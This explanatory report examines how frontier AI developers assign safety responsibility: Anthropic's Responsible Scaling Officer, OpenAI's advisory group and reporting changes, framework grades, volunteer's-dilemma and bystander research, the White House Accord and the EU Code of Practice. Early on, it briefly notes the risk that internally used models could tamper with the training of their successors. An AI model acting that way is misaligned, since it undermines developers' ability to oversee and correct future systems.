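# Safety Officers at AI Companies: Duties, Staffing and Legal Protection

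## Who answers for safety inside AI companies today

A safety officer at an AI company is a named person who answers for the company's decisions about risky models, or for keeping the company to its own published safety rules. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), OpenAI the Head of Preparedness, and Microsoft the Chief Responsible AI Officer. Many other developers name no such person in their safety policies and instead share the responsibility among teams, committees and the board of directors.

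Safety officers matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer must decide whether to train each model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release, delay or withdraw it. Each of these is a safety decision when the developer takes the model's risks into account. Internal use is included because a model can do harm before it reaches customers. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the danger that models used inside a developer could tamper with the training of their successors.

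Outsiders learn about these decisions mainly through safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and six that had promised but not published one. Frameworks began as voluntary statements but now carry some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to submit one to the EU's AI Office. What a framework says about who approves a release is therefore worth reading closely, though it remains unclear what would count as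 a violation of the California law.

### The three lines

Large companies in banking and other high-risk industries commonly divide their risk work into three lines. The first line runs the activity and is responsible for its risks. At a frontier developer, it consists of the researchers who train a model, the product teams that ship it and the executives who decide to go ahead. The second line oversees those risks by setting limits, examining the evidence and objecting when it is weak. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two.

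Suppose a product team wants to release a model and has reassuring test results. A risk officer in the second line reads the results, decides that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out dangerous behaviour, and objects. The chief executive releases the model anyway. This is an override, a superior's decision to proceed despite a safety officer's objection. Six months later, an auditor asks whether anyone recorded the objection and whether the chief executive had the authority to set it aside.

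These safety arrangements exist because of commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues explain that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that the wish to launch does not alone determine the decision. If the same person makes the decision and reviews it, the second line of defence has no independent reviewer.

### Duty, liability and protection

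A promise to test models before release binds the company. It becomes a personal duty when a specific person must make sure the tests happen and explain if they do not.

Personal liability means the fines, damages, professional bans or criminal penalties that an individual can face for breaching a duty. SB-53 fines the developer, so an employee whose neglect led to a fine would owe California nothing under that rule, though the employer might well fire them. Where officers are personally liable, a company can reduce the financial burden through indemnification, a promise to pay an officer's legal costs and, where the law allows, damages.

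Protection limits what the company may do to the officer. Dismissal protection bars the company from removing an officer for doing the job, or allows it only with the consent of the board or an outside body. Retaliation is broader than dismissal and includes any penalty for raising a concern, even exclusion from meetings. An officer can have duties without liability, or have either without protection. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer personal duties but no personal liability, and it doesn't restrict who may remove the officer.

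### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to appoint an RSO in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the same promise through each version up to 2.2, and it survived a complete rewrite in February 2026. Four revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In that version Anthropic makes one member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy, with duties that include:

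1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
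6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Anthropic listed the same six, word for word, in version 3.1 of April 2026.

The duty to review contracts matters because a partnership could commit the company to deliver a model, or to relax a safeguard for one customer, long before anyone has assessed the risks. Refusing at that point would cost the company money. For the duty on resources, Anthropic sets no minimum number of people, hours or qualifications, and no minimum amount of money or computing power. The RSO has to judge what is sufficient and then get it from colleagues who have other uses for it.

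Approving a model's deployment looks like first-line work for the RSO, while reviewing contracts and handling reports of violations look like second-line work. Stelling and colleagues, who graded version 2.2, could not tell which of the three lines Anthropic intended the RSO to belong to, and the current wording is no clearer. The same person helps draft the rules, applies them to a model, decides what they mean and receives reports of violations.

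Anthropic has some checks on this concentration of roles. Staff can take a report to an executive who does not answer to the RSO. The company regularly reviews its own implementation of the policy, and about once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures. That outside review is the closest equivalent here to a third line, but it covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company followed every step without assessing whether the RSO should have approved the model.

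### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

The RSO and the chief executive make the largest decisions together, based on a document called a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. It covers the models the company has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. For each threat, the company must set out the evidence on what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and then explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

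Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments as well. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the RSO, who approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an oversight body outside the board.

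So the board and the Trust ordinarily receive notice but have no vote. If a report needs approval from both the CEO and the RSO, either can block it, but Anthropic does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between them. Any other company that adopts this design should specify that.

Approving a Risk Report is also separate from approving a launch. Reports follow their own schedule, and Anthropic may release a model between two of them. If the new model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks. The RSO's authority over a launch between reports comes from the general duty to approve development and deployment decisions, but only "relevant" ones. The RSO presumably decides which decisions are relevant, since the RSO makes the judgment calls on interpretation.

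The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report themselves in one case, when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its model adds little danger because other developers' models pose much of that danger anyway. The report must then include a comparison with competitors and an account of what Anthropic has done to press for regulation. The extra check makes sense because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and standards can fall across the industry without anyone choosing that. The weak part is the trigger, because Anthropic does not say who judges whether the argument played a major role. The CEO and the RSO are best placed to judge, but they would lose the final say over the decision if they answered yes.

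Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated April 29, 2026, allowed the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers, whom the company had previously chosen after consulting the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). An external review is compulsory when a report covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust can each declare a report this heavily redacted, so the RSO cannot prevent a review by calling the redactions minor. The CEO and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

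Version 3.4 slightly narrowed access to unredacted reports. Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 of those employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Fewer people can now compare what the RSO approved with what the public was told.

The rewrite of February 2026 changed the RSO's job more than the listed duties suggest. According to GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The commitment had an exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, but in ordinary circumstances an RSO could justify a pause just by pointing to a missing safeguard. Under version 3 the company weighs risks against benefits,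 so an RSO who wants to delay a launch will more often have to persuade it that the risks outweigh the benefits. The company commits to a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every rival in building highly capable models, though it remains free to pause in others.

Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and Jared Kaplan succeeded him. Both are co-founders of Anthropic and held other senior jobs there while serving as RSO. A co-founder can get a hearing from the CEO when a newly hired compliance manager might not. But an executive whose other job is to build models belongs to the first line of defense, even while serving as RSO. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the RSO, so Anthropic can replace him without amending the policy or adding to its change log.

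### OpenAI's advisory group and Head of Preparedness

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee does much of the reviewing that Anthropic assigns to an officer. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews these reports to assess how capable a model has become in each category of danger that OpenAI tracks and how much risk remains after safeguards. It then recommends next steps to the company's leadership.

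In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI makes its leaders responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and lets them decide without the SAG's participation. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The SAG is therefore a fairly plain second-line body, and easier to classify than Anthropic's RSO. It is also weaker, because OpenAI's leaders may hear its advice and do something else, whereas at Anthropic the officer who reviews a Risk Report also has to approve it.

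OpenAI also has a named officer. In December 2025 it advertised for a Head of Preparedness at a salary of up to $555,000, and it filled the post in February 2026. The salary suggests that the company wanted someone senior. The post's authority over release decisions is less clear. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises and the leadership makes the final decision, and they found no executive risk officer. A Head of Preparedness might have great influence under such rules, but it would come from the person's standing with the leadership.

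### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and G42

Google DeepMind's published account of its governance has become vaguer. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that version 3.0 replaced these names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but an outsider who wants to know who answered for a particular release can no longer find even a committee's name in the framework.

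Meta's Frontier AI Framework refers to a specific leadership team and to the involvement of leaders from several disciplines, but names no risk officer. Although responsibility is collective, the steps for reaching a yes or no on a model are well defined. The graders rated this procedure at 75%, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The graders gave xAI 10% for its decision procedure and 0% for reporting risks to senior management. They saw some sign that the company had thought about risk owners, people who are each responsible for managing one particular risk, but found few details. A risk owner has a narrower job than a safety officer. If one person handles cyberattacks and another handles biological weapons, someone still has to consider the risks together and decide what to do with the model.

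G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has the most developed committee of the four. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Several of these jobs resemble a safety officer's, but the members answer for safety jointly. G42 commits to sending the board its capability test results at least every six months and to having outside auditors check compliance every year.

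Smaller or less prominent developers assign responsibility in other ways, some of them odd. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the Chief Scientist, who presumably also plays a large part in building the models. At Amazon, staff who find that a model has crossed a critical threshold report this to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed the model. Microsoft delegates risk management to designated senior executives and has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose duties Stelling and colleagues found unclear.

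### How the frameworks score on a risk officer

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 criteria, most adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". A score of 0% means the framework has nothing on the subject, 25% means limited information, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The table compares the scores for the risk officer with those for three other ways of assigning responsibility.

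| Company | Executive risk officer | Owners for each key risk | Committee advising management | Management risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
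| xAI | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve companies score zero for an officer, so the median is zero. Anthropic scores highest for an officer, Microsoft for risk owners, OpenAI for an advisory committee and G42 for a management committee. Each has worked out one of these roles or committees in detail, but none has combined an officer with a strong committee, at least on paper.

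The criterion makes up about 0.8% of a company's total score. It counts for 16.7% of a group of criteria called "advisory and challenge", which makes up 20% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. OpenAI scored zero for the officer but still beat Anthropic on advisory and challenge by 48% to 39%, largely because of the SAG. A zero in the first column is therefore poor evidence that a company governs its risks badly.

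The larger limitation is that SaferAI graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company that employs a powerful safety officer but leaves the post out of its framework would score zero, while Anthropic would have kept its 75% even if the RSO had never refused anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. G42's score needs further caution because SaferAI had helped write the company's framework.

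Anthropic's grade was based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The graders quoted the RSO's duties to approve "model training or deployment decisions" and to oversee the allocation of sufficient resources. Version 3.4 keeps both duties but changes "training" to "development", so the grade would probably be the same.

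## Choosing between one named officer and shared responsibility

Most developers whose frameworks SaferAI graded do not describe a safety officer. Whether they should appoint one depends partly on how people behave when objecting to a risky launch is optional for everyone.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose ten engineers have seen evidence in a test log that a new model is more useful for cyberattacks than the company acknowledges in its release report. If any one of them objects, the company will re-examine the model before launching it, and all ten will be glad. But the one who objects will sit through unpleasant meetings and may lose a bonus. So each engineer wants someone to object but would prefer that a colleague do it.

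Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models situations like this as a game. Each of n people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person acts, everyone gets a benefit b, but anyone who acts loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets zero.

An engineer does best to object only if they expect no one else to. The game therefore has n stable outcomes, one for each engineer, in which that engineer objects and the rest keep quiet. Diekmann (1993) noted that people usually cannot reach these outcomes without coordination, because they have no way to settle whose turn it is.

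People who cannot coordinate may end up in what game theorists call the mixed equilibrium, where everyone waits with the same probability q. Acting and waiting must then be equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better one:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

The left side is the certain payoff from acting. The right side is the payoff from waiting, which is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 people acts. Solving for q gives (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people wait is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table gives the results when c is a quarter of b.

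| People who could object | Chance that each one objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 25% |

Adding people makes silence more likely, because each person becomes so much less willing to object that the extra people don't make up for it. Each person's expected payoff is also only b − c, the same as if they always objected, even though the group needs just one objection.

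Naming an officer solves the coordination problem because everyone knows who is expected to object, and the officer knows that nobody else will. If b is larger than c, the officer objects, and the chance that all ten stay silent falls from 21% to zero.

By the same reasoning, appointing a sole officer fails when c is larger than b for that officer, who then never objects. Here b is only what the officer personally gains from a safer launch, which may be tiny compared with the benefit to the public, and c could be the loss of the officer's career. Naming such a person can be worse than naming nobody, because the ten engineers produce an objection 79% of the time when left to themselves and none if they stand back for an officer who won't object.

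So a company that appoints an officer also has to give the officer enough reason to object. Protection from dismissal lowers c. With a penalty p for keeping quiet, the officer will object whenever b + p is larger than c. A company can also look for someone who cares a great deal about the outcome, but that is hard to write into a rule.

Some of the game's assumptions fit an AI company poorly. In the game, one objection is always enough, whereas OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. Objections in the game are also always correct, so it doesn't account for an officer who blocks harmless models. Finally, the players cannot talk to each other, as members of a committee with an agenda and recorded votes can, so the dilemma describes a large research staff better than the committee that reviews its work.

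Several people can also share the cost of acting. Weesie and Franzen, who give a committee member's veto as an example of the dilemma, analysed a version in which everyone who acts splits the cost equally. People are then more willing to act, though larger groups are still more likely to have nobody act. With the same cost ratio of a quarter, the chance that nobody acts drops from 6% to 2% for two people and from 21% to 8% for ten. A company that lets several engineers sign one objection gets some of this benefit without appointing anyone.

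### Diffusion of responsibility in experiments

People tend to leave a task to others who could also do it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané (1968) ran the classic test, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings, including one of a person who seemed to have a seizure. The experimenters varied how many people the student believed were listening.

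Of the students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. After six minutes, the figures had risen to 100%, 85% and 62%.

The drop from 85% to 31% is a weaker argument for naming one person than it looks, because the victim needs only one helper. If five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that none of them acted would have been 16%. For two listeners at 62% it would have been 14%, and for a single listener it was 15%. By that calculation the victim was about equally safe in all three groups, though the similarity may be partly luck because the samples were small, with 13 students in two of the groups and 26 in the third. Even so, individual reluctance is different from collective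 failure, which is what a safety officer is supposed to prevent.

Later work supports the distinction. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

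Laboratory versions of Diekmann's game give similar results. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, varied group size and found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, although the theory predicts a rise. The 21% in the table above is therefore a poor forecast of how often ten engineers would all stay silent.

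The evidence on naming someone is more encouraging. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, had one actor leave a radio on a New York beach and another steal it. Of the sunbathers whom the radio's owner had asked to watch it, 95% tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% of those with whom the owner had only made small talk. The short request changed what most people did by making one particular person responsible.

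These experiments make it plausible that a named officer would pay closer attention to warning signs. They are much weaker evidence that the officer would act on them if that required a serious personal sacrifice. The sunbather saw the theft happen and had to confront a stranger, not a boss. A safety officer may have to oppose the chief executive over ambiguous test results, has weeks to find reasons for doing nothing, and will still have to work with the same people afterwards.

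### Workplaces that made someone responsible

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined diversity measures at 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002. It combined employers' workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace adopted each measure. The study then tracked how the make-up of management changed after adoption, while allowing for lasting differences between workplaces.

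The least effective measures were diversity training and diversity evaluations, which rate managers partly on their record of promoting women and minorities. Making somebody responsible for progress had the broadest effects. After a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds that its managers were white women, black women or black men rose by about 11% to 14%, depending on the group. Workplaces that made staff or a committee responsible for progress also got better results from their other programmes, including training.

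The study also covered diversity committees, whose members usually came from several departments. After a workplace set up a committee, the odds rose by about 12% for black men and 27% for black women, with white women in between. Committees thus did about as well as full-time staff, or better, although the study is often read as an argument for appointing an officer. The successful workplaces all gave identifiable people the job of checking progress, and it made little difference whether there was one or several.

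The researchers did not assign measures at random, so employers who were serious about diversity may have been more likely both to appoint staff and to promote women for other reasons. Diversity work also differs from AI safety work. A diversity manager can compare this year's figures with last year's and try again, while a safety officer may have to stop a single launch in a particular week, and the right decision may produce no measurable result. The study is most relevant to the routine part of the safety officer's job, such as making sure that tests take place and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.

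### The case for sharing responsibility

People who favour sharing argue that the engineers who build a model know its risks best. NASA's space shuttle programme gives this some support. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

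But the engineers' knowledge did not stop the launch. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A company that leaves safety to its engineers gets better estimates of the risk, but it still needs someone with authority who will act on them. Engineers at an AI company may also own shares that gain value from a successful product launch, and if so, their estimates deserve less trust than the shuttle engineers' did.

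A second worry is that one person can be wrong. If three reviewers each judge a model correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the three is correct about 90% of the time. The improvement shrinks if all three read the same flawed test report, as members of a safety committee often would. It would be better for each reviewer to examine the raw results separately and write down a judgment before the committee meets.

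A single officer can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the people whose work they are supposed to check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

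The experiment supports the worry about capture, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from pay. It is a poor argument for a committee, because if the company pays every member, they all face the same pressure as a single officer would. A company that fears capture needs an outsider it did not choose. The next section covers evidence on bank risk officers, which bears on how far an insider's reporting line can make up for the lack of such an outsider.

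The last argument is that everyone else may stop caring once somebody is in charge. Airline cockpits are a fair test of this, because the captain has final authority and the first officer is there partly to catch the captain's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994), in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and in more than 80% the captain was flying the aircraft. First officers evidently found it hard to correct the person in charge.

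The Board looked only at accidents, so it could not count the flights on which a first officer spoke up and no accident followed. The diversity study is some evidence on the other side, since programmes that depended on ordinary managers worked better when somebody else was responsible for the results. There seems to be no published evidence about AI companies. A developer could produce some with little effort by recording how many concerns its researchers raise before and after it appoints a safety officer.

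So the case for one officer is strongest for tasks that must be done but that each person might leave to a colleague, such as answering a reported concern. It is weaker for judging whether a model is dangerous, where more knowledge and more independent opinions help. Two recent sets of rules divide the work differently, and only one includes a role for a single officer.

### The White House Accord

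On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the main commitments. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and deployment and keep them from hacking into other systems. It must "empower an internal team" to make sure that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee oversees the arrangement and receives reports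 from the internal teams and the auditors.

The Accord does not name an individual post. The six executives signed it personally, but it gives none of them a specific duty inside the company. Its commitments also do not cover who approves a release, so a company could do everything it promised and still let the head of product approve releases alone.

The wording also overlaps, since both the internal team and the board committee have to ensure that the company fixes problems. If an auditor finds a serious weakness, the team may assume that the committee will press for a repair, while the committee assumes that the team is already handling it. A company can avoid this two-player volunteer's dilemma by giving the team a deadline for each repair and having the committee step in if the team misses it.

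The auditor is another weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December 2026 to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to aim for the board committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. A company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as the Gujarat factories were before the experiment.

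The division of labour may outlast the voluntary agreement, because the signatories accepted that writing these steps into law could make sense over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) points out that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already includes many of the same principles. Legislators who copy the Accord should at least add a provision on who is accountable for the internal team's work. They could adapt wording from the laws that already require a named person, discussed under personal duties below.

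### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes into much more detail. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 of them. The text of Commitment 8, which covers the allocation of responsibility, is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy. A company that signs the Code has to define four responsibilities:

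- *Oversight* means watching over the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners and checking how they do the work.
- *Assurance* means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

The company may spread these responsibilities across its board, executives, operational teams and auditors to suit its structure. For companies that want more certainty, the Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to meet the requirement. A company can choose another arrangement if its responsibilities are clear.

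Under the presumed arrangement, a board committee or another independent body handles oversight. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk and delegate parts of the responsibility to the managers below them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework, supports and monitors the work. Under the Code, this executive "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. A chief audit executive or someone similar provides assurance, with help from internal audit and, where appropriate, outsiders.

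| Work | White House Accord | EU Code's presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk | The company, with no post specified | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Checking that the controls work | An internal team | At least one executive without research or product duties |
| Independent assessment | An outside auditor or evaluator | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |
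| Oversight | An independent committee of the board | A board committee or another independent body |

The presumed arrangement closely follows the three lines described earlier, with the board above them. It also addresses the argument that engineers know the most, because the people who create the risk remain responsible for it, and an executive is added whose only interest is in checking how they manage it. An RSO who also leads research at Anthropic could not be that executive, so the company would have to give the monitoring job to someone else or defend a different arrangement.

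At smaller companies, one board member may take on most of the oversight, and the board can review the company's processes from time to time in place of an internal audit department. These companies still need at least one executive who supports and monitors the work, though the wording for small companies does not repeat the ban on research and product duties.

Making one person responsible is most useful when time is short. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An engineer who notices the connection on a Friday evening may reasonably assume that someone senior has already told the authorities. If one executive is responsible for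 the response, the engineer knows whom to call, and the executive cannot claim that the report was another department's job.

The Code also has gaps. Commitment 8 does not make approving a release a separate responsibility. The glossary treats a risk report as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the company chooses who approves it. Because the Code calls for "at least one" executive, a company could name two or three, who could then wait for each other to act. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the Code's stated objectives, which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

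### Hybrid designs

The EU's presumed arrangement is already a hybrid, since many people own parts of the risk and one executive can be responsible for checking them. A company could go further and divide the work task by task. Anyone who works on a model could raise a concern, and one officer would have to answer it in writing by a fixed date, either acting on it or explaining why not. The board committee would see the answers and any that were late, so it would notice if the officer stayed silent. Engineers would find it easier to object, because they could file a concern instead of fighting a launch.

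Anthropic's channels for reporting violations provide part of this, but its published policy sets no deadline for a reply. The route that bypasses the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is worth copying, because the complaint may be about the officer.

Another option is to require the officer's signature before a launch. The volunteer's dilemma arises when a launch goes ahead unless someone objects. With a signature requirement, the launch waits if nobody speaks, and the people who want it have to seek out the officer. Anthropic's joint approval of Risk Reports by the CEO and the RSO works this way. Two signatures can still become a formality if each person signs because the other has. The company can reduce that risk by requiring both to write down their reasons before they see each other's.

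Companies that prefer a committee can keep it and name one member who answers for its work. The diversity study suggests that a committee with a clear job can do as well as dedicated staff. At OpenAI, for instance, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group could be personally responsible for ensuring that the group reviews every major launch and that its advice reaches the leadership before the decision. The members would still judge the risks together, which would keep the advantage of several opinions. A chair who dominates the discussion would undo much of that advantage, which is a reason to collect the members' written views before the discussion.

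A single officer also needs a deputy, since a two-day reporting deadline could pass while the officer is on holiday. The company should decide in advance which of them is on duty, because if both are on duty at once, each can assume that the other has filed the report.

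## Placing the officer: reporting line, access and power to stop a release

A capable safety officer can still be ineffective if they report to the person whose launch is in question, or hear about a worrying test only after the model has shipped. The company therefore has to decide whom the officer reports to, what they may see, whether they can stop a release or only advise on it, and who can overrule their objections.

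### Whom the officer reports to

Suppose the head of safety thinks a model needs three more weeks of testing, but the head of research has promised it to the product team by Friday. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the objection goes to the person who made the promise and decides the head of safety's pay.

Reporting to the chief executive avoids that conflict and gives the officer a boss who can order a launch delayed the same day. But the chief executive usually wants the launch too. A board committee is further from commercial pressure, though it may meet only a few times a year and gets most of its information from managers. An officer who reports to both can take ordinary disagreements to the chief executive and go to the committee when the disagreement is with the chief executive.

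Placing safety under research looks like the worst option on this account, yet OpenAI chose it in July 2026. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a Wired report, gives her new title as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Heidecke was one of several safety leaders who left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

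Chen said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There are good reasons for a safety team to work beside the researchers. It can object to a training method months before the model is finished, when the method is easier to change. If the team first sees the model when it is finished, it can do little more than approve it, delay it or ask for filters around it. Short release cycles make early involvement more important because they leave less time for a separate review at the end.

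The objection is that safety lost its independent reporting line. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. An objection from Jain to a release therefore passes through two managers responsible for research before it reaches anyone who isn't. Glaese could not be the monitoring executive in the EU Code's presumed arrangement, since that executive must have no research duties. Faster releases are also a reason to doubt Chen's conclusion, because they add to the pressure to approve a model on time, which an independent line is meant to withstand. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put safety under a research lead.

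Chen and his critics are partly talking about different jobs. Making a model safer during training is first-line work and belongs close to research. Judging whether the model is safe enough is second-line work, which a small review team outside research can do. At OpenAI, the board committee described below does some review outside the research line.

### Changes at OpenAI since July

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that different people lead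 on different risks, but they disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists.

Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness, a post OpenAI had advertised eight months earlier, and mentions no successor. Jain, who is two levels below the chief research officer, now seems to be the closest thing OpenAI has to a single safety officer.

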